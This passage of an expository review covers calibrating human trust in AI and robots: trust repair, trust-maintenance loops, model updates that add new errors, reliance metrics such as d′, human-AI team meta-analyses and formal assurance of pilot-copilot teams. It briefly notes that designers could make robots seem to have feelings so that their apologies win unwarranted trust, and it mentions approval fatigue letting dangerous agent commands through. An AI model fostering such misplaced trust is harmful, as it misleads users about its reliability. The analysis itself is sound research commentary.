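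Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot can't do a task any better but repairs trust effectively, people are likely to trust it when they shouldn't. Their results suggest that a designer could bring this about by encouraging people to believe that the robot has feelings, which would make its apologies more effective. They note that many scholars would consider encouraging this belief deceptive.

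The best response to a mistake is usually to fix its cause and show the user the result. Sen and Lee cite research in which people trusted robots more than they had at the start after the robots showed they had improved. Apologies and promises alone did not have this effect. After a fix, the clerk's assistant could reread last month's handwritten invoices and show her how many it now gets right. If it can't improve, it should tell her what to check.

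### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

Webb and Hunt think that research has concentrated too much on repair. They work on robots for emergencies such as searching a damaged building, where trust may slip without any obvious mistake, or where a task may suddenly require more of it. They build on an idea that Hunt and other colleagues set out in 2023, "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. ("Satisficing" is settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.)

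Before a mission, the team would survey its members' trust, explain how the robots make decisions, and agree on when a person should take more control. During the mission, the system would run a continuous loop:

1. It looks for signs of trust in people's behaviour, such as how often they delegate to the robot, override it or keep their distance from it.
2. It combines these signs into an estimate of how much each person trusts each robot, and compares this with what the task requires.
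3. If trust is too low, the robot explains itself, apologises or moves closer. If trust is too high, it warns people about its limits.
4. If the task requires more trust than the robot can or should have, a person takes over some of its decisions.

Afterwards, the team would use the logs to ask whether other actions would have worked better.

The fourth step is the most useful addition to the work on repair. If people don't trust a robot near civilians, an operator can steer it through that part of the building, so the robot doesn't have to win their trust. Similarly, the clerk's assistant could stop entering handwritten invoices by itself and show her each amount beside the scan. She wouldn't need to trust it with those invoices and could keep using it for the rest.

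The main evidence comes from one experiment with 22 people. Each worked with two robots in a test area of about 200 square metres, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant complained, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could monitor this matching as an early warning. But the study found only a correlation in a small group, and nobody has tested the whole loop.

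The behavioural signs are also ambiguous. Webb and Hunt say that heavier reliance and fewer interventions may indicate strong trust, but people who are tired or overloaded also intervene less. The testers in Anthropic's study who let dangerous commands through after fifty prompts hadn't necessarily come to trust the agent. A system that treated their clicks as evidence of trust might not detect a problem.

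Aiming for "enough" trust to complete a mission can push trust in the wrong direction, because the mission may require people to trust a robot more than its record justifies. Webb and Hunt include warnings against overtrust, but deciding when to give one requires a separate estimate of the robot's reliability. Without that estimate, the system can keep people cooperative without keeping their trust accurate. A chat assistant would also need different signs of trust, since it has no movements to match. One possibility is to track how often the clerk opens the scan before approving an amount and compare that with the error rate for each kind of invoice.

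### Trust as a relationship

In Webb and Hunt's loop, trust is still mainly a quantity to measure and adjust. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue for a relational view, in which trust depends on how the person and the machine respond to each other over time. They contrast this with supervisory control, where the designer's job is to give the operator the right information at the right moment. They agree that people need good information, but in complex work people often have to decide before anyone has enough of it, and more can overwhelm them.

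Their central concept is responsivity, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They are developing a way to assess machines on five criteria:

- **Ability:** the machine has the resources for the task, and says so in good time when it doesn't.
- **Human-centred:** it anticipates the person's needs and notices when they have missed something.
- **Collaboration:** it makes clear who is doing what, and takes the initiative when appropriate.
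- **Contextualisation:** it notices changes in its surroundings, in the person's feedback and in its own abilities.
- **Prioritisation:** it puts shared goals ahead of one person's local goals when they conflict.

Suppose the clerk corrects a misread amount from a bakery that has just changed its invoices. In the supervisory picture, the matter ends there, but on the relational view, what happens next matters more. A responsive assistant would look for the same mistake in the bakery's other invoices and ask whether the change is permanent. The clerk would then have a reason to tell the assistant about the next change in advance, so it would make fewer mistakes. Her trust would depend partly on how the assistant used her corrections, which a monthly accuracy figure doesn't show.

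This is a useful addition, but it is still mostly a theory. Chiou and Lee found support for their criteria in earlier research and plan to test them on people. The criteria also assess only the machine, although the theory is about both the person and the machine. Responsiveness can also conflict with reliability. An assistant that accepts every correction will seem very responsive, even when the clerk has misread the invoice and the correction is wrong.

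### When a better model makes the team worse

Users also have to revise their trust each time developers replace the system, even if nothing has gone wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate replacement can make the team perform worse.

In one study, online workers played a game in which they sorted objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares. For each object, workers could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no gain or loss. Accepting every answer would break even on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

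After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the update added no new kinds of error. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small ones. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. The first group did better than they would have without an update. The second group did worse because they had to learn the new pattern of errors, even though their Marvin had also become more accurate.

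Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user if it stays right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. Since developers can't track what every user trusts, they also propose a general compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Simulated updates to models predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults scored from 0.40 to 0.76, even though the new models were better overall. Real updates may score higher, since the old models in these simulations learned from only 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000.

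Developers can improve the compatibility score by penalising a new model more heavily for mistakes that the old one didn't make. Up to a point, this made the models more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user, though the benefit varied widely between users.

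Suppose the developer of the clerk's assistant releases a version that reads handwriting much better and fixes the eight old errors on printed invoices. But the new version starts to mishandle credit notes, which are printed documents for money that a supplier owes the wholesaler. The clerk receives 40 credit notes a month, and the new version enters 32 of them as payments.

| | Old version | New version |
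|---|---|---|
| Errors on 800 printed documents | 8 | 32 |
| Errors on 200 handwritten invoices | 80 | 10 |
| All errors | 88 | 42 |
| Errors that get through if she checks only handwriting | 8 | 32 |

The assistant makes less than half as many errors, but she misses four times as many. If the new version still gets every handwritten invoice right that the old one did, its compatibility score is 880 ÷ 912, or 0.96. This high score doesn't reflect whether she catches the new errors. It would be the same if all 32 had been on handwritten invoices, where she would have caught them. A developer who uses the score should therefore also calculate it separately for the cases that users tend not to check.

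The workers in Bansal's study learned immediately whether each answer was right, so they could adapt during the game. The clerk may not learn of a duplicate payment for weeks, since few suppliers will promptly report one.

### What to tell users and what to retest

A release note that says "accuracy up from 91% to 96%" would be true here, and would encourage her to check less. A developer should tell users:

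- when the version changed, before they rely on the new one
- which kinds of task got worse, with an example of each new error
- which old weaknesses have gone, so that users can stop checking for them
- whether the system now does anything without asking, or has different tools or memory
- how long they can keep the old version

The developer won't know about every error an update introduces, so users need to run their own tests. They should start with the work they no longer check, because a new error there will do the most harm. They should also retry tasks the system used to get wrong, and check that it still follows their standing instructions and requests approval before any action they can't undo. If it reports its confidence, they should measure again how often it is right when it reports 95%.

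The easiest way to do this is to keep a set of old cases with known answers and run each new version on it. The set should include several examples of every kind of case, however rare. If the clerk checked 50 random printed documents, she would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error, but the sample would contain only two or three credit notes, so she might not see the pattern. Running the new version on ten old credit notes would almost certainly reveal it.

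Once she knows about the credit notes, the update is a clear improvement. She can check only those 40 documents, which is a fifth of the checking she did before, and about ten errors a month will get through, up by two.

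## Testing whether trust is well placed and the team does better

Testing the assistant on old invoices can show how well it reads them, but only testing it together with the clerk can show whether she catches its mistakes. Suppose a university is considering an AI system that reads applicants' foreign school certificates and marks each applicant as qualified or not qualified. An admissions officer sees the answer and makes the final decision. The university wants to know whether officers accept the system's answers when they should, and whether the officer and the system together decide better than either would alone.

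### Setting up the test

The university could work in this order:

1. Define the decision and the cost of each error. Wrongly refusing an applicant may cost her a year, while wrongly admitting one may cost the university some extra teaching.
2. Settle the right answers, by having several experts judge each certificate separately.
3. Measure the officers alone, the system alone and the two together, on comparable cases and with as much time as officers will really have.
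4. Plant known errors among the system's answers.
5. Have officers record their own answer first in some of the cases.
6. Repeat the measurements on fresh cases that nobody used to adjust the system or train the officers.

Establishing the right answers for a test can take a lot of work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the debt collector. Three law students independently checked each legal requirement, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. By this standard, 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment. If the researchers had used the court's rulings as the right answers, they would have marked an AI system wrong for finding those defects.

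The researchers then tested 66 law students with and without an assistant that cited the passage behind each recommendation. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The researchers consider the test conservative because the students had more time than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case. But attorneys in a hurry might open fewer of the citations.

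Planted errors matter more as systems improve, because a system that is 95% accurate makes only ten mistakes in 200 cases. But tests with planted errors can overstate how well officers catch mistakes in ordinary work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, cites evidence that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so officers will probably catch a larger share of mistakes when one case in five contains one.

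The fifth step separates reliance from agreement, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also does. Answering before seeing advice can change how people use it, so the university should have people answer first in only part of the test.

### Asking people whether they trust the system

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, most often one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven statements that express trust and five that express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, because people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Some researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

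Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this practice with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. The ratings didn't fit a single scale, but separate scales for trust and distrust fit acceptably. A single score can hide mixed feelings. An officer who gives all twelve statements seven out of seven, perhaps because she trusts the system with German certificates and fears it with others, would average 4.5. A colleague with no opinion who gives every statement a four would average 4. The university should therefore report trust and distrust separately.

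The other ways to measure trust are to watch what people do and to record their physiological responses. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) compare all three approaches in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. The table applies them to the admissions officers.

| Measure | Example | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Officers rate how dependable the system is | Learning what officers think and why | One score can't show how trust varies between cases or over time |
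| Behaviour | How often they accept right and wrong answers, or change their own answer to match | Learning what happens to applicants | The same click can come from trust, haste or a daily target |
| Physiology | Eye movements or brain responses | Following changes without interrupting the work | It needs equipment, and the signals may have other causes |

Behaviour matters most in this test, and questionnaires predict it poorly. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials.

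Some studies do find a strong relationship, and pooled figures can mislead in either direction. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with the AI, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But the correlation was negative within each of the three groups the paper reports separately, though not significantly in one. This can happen when groups that trust the AI more on average also agree with it more, even though the more trusting people within each group agree with it less. If the university compared only departments' average trust and acceptance, it could draw the wrong conclusion about individual officers.

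A questionnaire is still useful for finding out why officers dislike or avoid a system, but it can't replace counting how often they accept the system's mistakes.

### Two hundred certificates

Suppose two groups of officers each judge the same 200 certificates, and the system is right about 160 of them. Each decision has only two options, so an officer who rejects the system's answer is correct exactly when that answer is wrong.

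| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 160 | 152 | 136 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Correct final decisions | 164 (82%) | 164 (82%) |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 70% | 30% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 5% | 15% |

Group 1 accepts most of the system's mistakes, while group 2 rejects three times as many of the system's correct answers as group 1 does. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference, because both groups score about the same, slightly above the system's 80%.

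Signal detection theory separates two things that affect these rates: how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and how willing they are to accept answers in general. The first is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For group 1, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.70) is 0.52, so d′ is about 1.12. For group 2, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.56. An officer who accepted right and wrong answers equally often would have a d′ of zero.

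General willingness to accept is the average of the same two z values. It is 1.08 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 2, where zero would mean no leaning either way. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call the result the criterion.)

So group 2 is better at spotting wrong answers but too suspicious for a system that is right 80% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, group 2 could get about 85% of its decisions right with the same d′ by accepting more often. It would accept 95% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, so its overreliance would rise while its decisions improved. Group 1 is already close to the best it can do with its d′, so telling its officers to be more careful would gain almost nothing. They need a better way to check answers, such as a link to the relevant line of the certificate.

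The university should be careful with these figures because they depend on only 40 wrong answers. If we treat every decision as independent, the difference in willingness is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. Each group would need to judge about 500 certificates for a d′ difference of this size to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The formula also assumes that officers' impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

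### Counting the reward lost

Two teams with equal accuracy can still cause different amounts of harm. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a measure that can account for this. The measure, called the trust calibration distance, is the total reward the team would have earned by following the best opinion in every case, minus the reward it actually earned. Henrique and Santos interpret it as the reward lost through misplaced trust.

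If every correct decision earns one point, the distance is 200 − 164 = 36 for both groups. Suppose instead that a wrong refusal loses five points and a wrong admission loses one. If 24 of group 1's 36 mistakes are wrong refusals, but only 12 of group 2's are, the distance becomes 132 for group 1 and 84 for group 2.

The measure doesn't show whether people trusted too much or too little. It also includes losses unrelated to trust. If the officer and the system both misjudge a certificate, no choice between their opinions would have helped, but the mistake still adds to the distance.

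Henrique and Santos also try to reduce the distance with an algorithm called a contextual bandit. In each case, it receives the facts and everyone's opinions, picks an answer, and uses the reward that answer earns to adjust its later picks. Opinions that match the algorithm's pick get a "trust" label, and the others get a "distrust" label.

They tested this on records of 21 doctors who had diagnosed bowel lesions from video. The doctors were right about 80% of the time alone and 85% with an AI system, which was right 87% of the time by itself. The best of three bandit algorithms reached about 96%. But the records contain 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 lesions, so each lesion appeared about 17 times on average, and the algorithm may have partly learned the correct diagnoses for particular lesions. No doctor saw the algorithm's advice, so the study can't show whether people would follow it.

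The results also varied by algorithm. On another dataset of yes-or-no predictions, one of the three algorithms was right only 40% of the time. The method also needs prompt feedback, which an admissions office doesn't have. The office waits a year or more to learn how the students it admitted are doing, and it may never learn how the applicants it refused would have done.

### Do teams beat their best member?

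*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The teams therefore did not, on average, achieve complementarity.

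The result depended heavily on which member was stronger. The team beat the stronger member by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the team 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

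In October 2026 the same researchers published an update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) that covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern: teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better member alone by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap and the tasks differ, so it doesn't show that teamwork has got worse.

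Both analyses compare the team with the human or the AI, whichever scored higher in the experiment. When the two are about equally good, luck partly decides which scores higher, so the standard is a little too high. The updated shortfall is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' own checks were small.

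One encouraging result for designers in the update is that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, and studies that divided the work this way may differ from the rest in other ways, but it fits the older evidence. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so that person could overrule the AI even when it was right.

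In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) show how little combining human and AI answers can improve on the AI alone. They gave people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini questions on knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised the score only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even always picking the correct answer when either had it would have raised the score to only about 78%.

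Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, their improvement was not statistically significant.

GPT-5-mini was a small model, and the participants were online workers rather than specialists. A stronger model would probably leave fewer mistakes for such workers to catch, while experts might catch more of them.

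### Whether human review then makes things worse

*Humanwashing* (2026) uses the 2024 meta-analysis to argue that better models may lead to worse outcomes once people are involved. The admissions example supports only part of this claim. If the system improves from 80% to 95% accuracy and both groups keep accepting the same shares of its right and wrong answers, group 1's accuracy rises to about 92% and group 2's to about 84%. Both groups do better than before, but worse than the system alone.

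The 2024 results are consistent with this. When the AI was the stronger member, teams did worse than the AI alone but gained more over people working alone. Human review can therefore make results less accurate than the AI's alone, even while a better model makes the team more accurate.

Whether to keep review depends on how much harm each mistake does, as well as on accuracy. In 200 cases, the improved system makes ten mistakes. Group 1 would catch three of them but change nine or ten right answers to wrong ones. Its review would be worthwhile only if a mistake it caught did at least three times as much harm as one it introduced. This could be true if officers mainly stopped wrong refusals and occasionally let in a weak applicant, but review would be hard to defend if they did the reverse.

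This calculation leaves out some good reasons to involve people. An officer may know that a school has changed its grading, which the system may not take into account. Someone has to answer to a refused applicant, and someone has to notice if an update makes the system worse. But these reasons don't require letting every officer overturn every answer with a click. The university could ask officers to name the evidence for a reversal and send disputed cases to a second person. It could then test whether officers overturn fewer correct answers while catching at least as many mistakes.

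Higher volume can also make a good review process inadequate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI tools triple the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate. The number of harmful approvals still rises by half. Even if the system is accurate, someone has to handle the extra cases.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further and argues that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent because meaningful review takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. This is a serious problem when a reviewer would have to redo a long analysis to check it. But the argument is too strong as a general claim, since the law students with the court assistant were both faster and more accurate. Their work consisted of separate requirements, each of which they could check against a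 cited passage.

The case for human involvement may also be stronger for agents that work on a computer for the user. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of Magentic-UI and two other systems that let people steer the agent, and reports that these systems enabled better performance than full autonomy. By correcting a misunderstanding, a user adds something the agent lacks, while an officer who rereads the same certificate may add very little.

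So an organisation can't assume that review helps or harms. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state as an assumption. That seems the right default for the university, particularly if it plans to cite the officers' review as a safeguard.

### Proving a team's properties before it flies

For some teams, failure is too dangerous to allow even in a test. In a NASA-sponsored project, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, studied a pilot and an autonomous copilot flying a small city aircraft. In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable, and the copilot detects that readings from two other sensors don't match the GPS. In another, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the team must choose another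 place to land.

They began with the rules that airlines teach human crews, such as waiting for a colleague to acknowledge a message, and turned them into precise requirements for the copilot and the pilot. A program then checked whether the team would have certain properties in every situation their model allowed, as long as each member met its requirements. One property is that the aircraft keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that the sensor is unreliable.

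The researchers then built the copilot and ran it in a flight simulator. They also translated its rules into a form that a second program could check against the copilot's requirements. The whole process exposed nine errors, including some in the translation. One error allowed the copilot to recommend switching to another sensor without checking that the new one was reliable. This error could easily have gone unnoticed in a few simulated flights, because it matters only when two sensors fail.

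The proofs depend on the pilot answering every warning about a sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can really place requirements on a human. They suggest testing in a simulator whether people behave as expected, and using the controls to enforce some of that behaviour, for example by disabling the "abort landing" button when the aircraft isn't landing.

Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, examined what happens when the pilot doesn't respond. Two of the team's required properties then failed. One was that the pilot responds. The other failure was more serious, because the aircraft could keep using an unreliable sensor when a reliable one was available. Their extended copilot can switch sensors by itself in some cases if the pilot hasn't responded within five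 seconds. It also learns which warnings a pilot wants, but the trials of that learning used a script instead of a human pilot.

Such a model can easily include a pilot who doesn't answer, but a pilot who answers promptly and wrongly is harder to handle because the team can meet every requirement and still do the wrong thing. If the pilot wrongly insists that the GPS is working, the proof guarantees that the aircraft will keep using it. The proof covers whether the pilot's authority is preserved, but not how often the pilot will use it badly or how tiredness and false alarms affect that.

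Those estimates have to come from experiments with people. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) argue that we need relevant, reproducible research to assure the safety of new ways of dividing work between pilots and machines. Researchers could plant true and false sensor warnings in a simulator and calculate the pilots' d′, as the university did for its officers.

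The university could also prove that its software never sends a refusal until an officer has opened the certificate, but it would still need to plant errors to find out whether she had read it.
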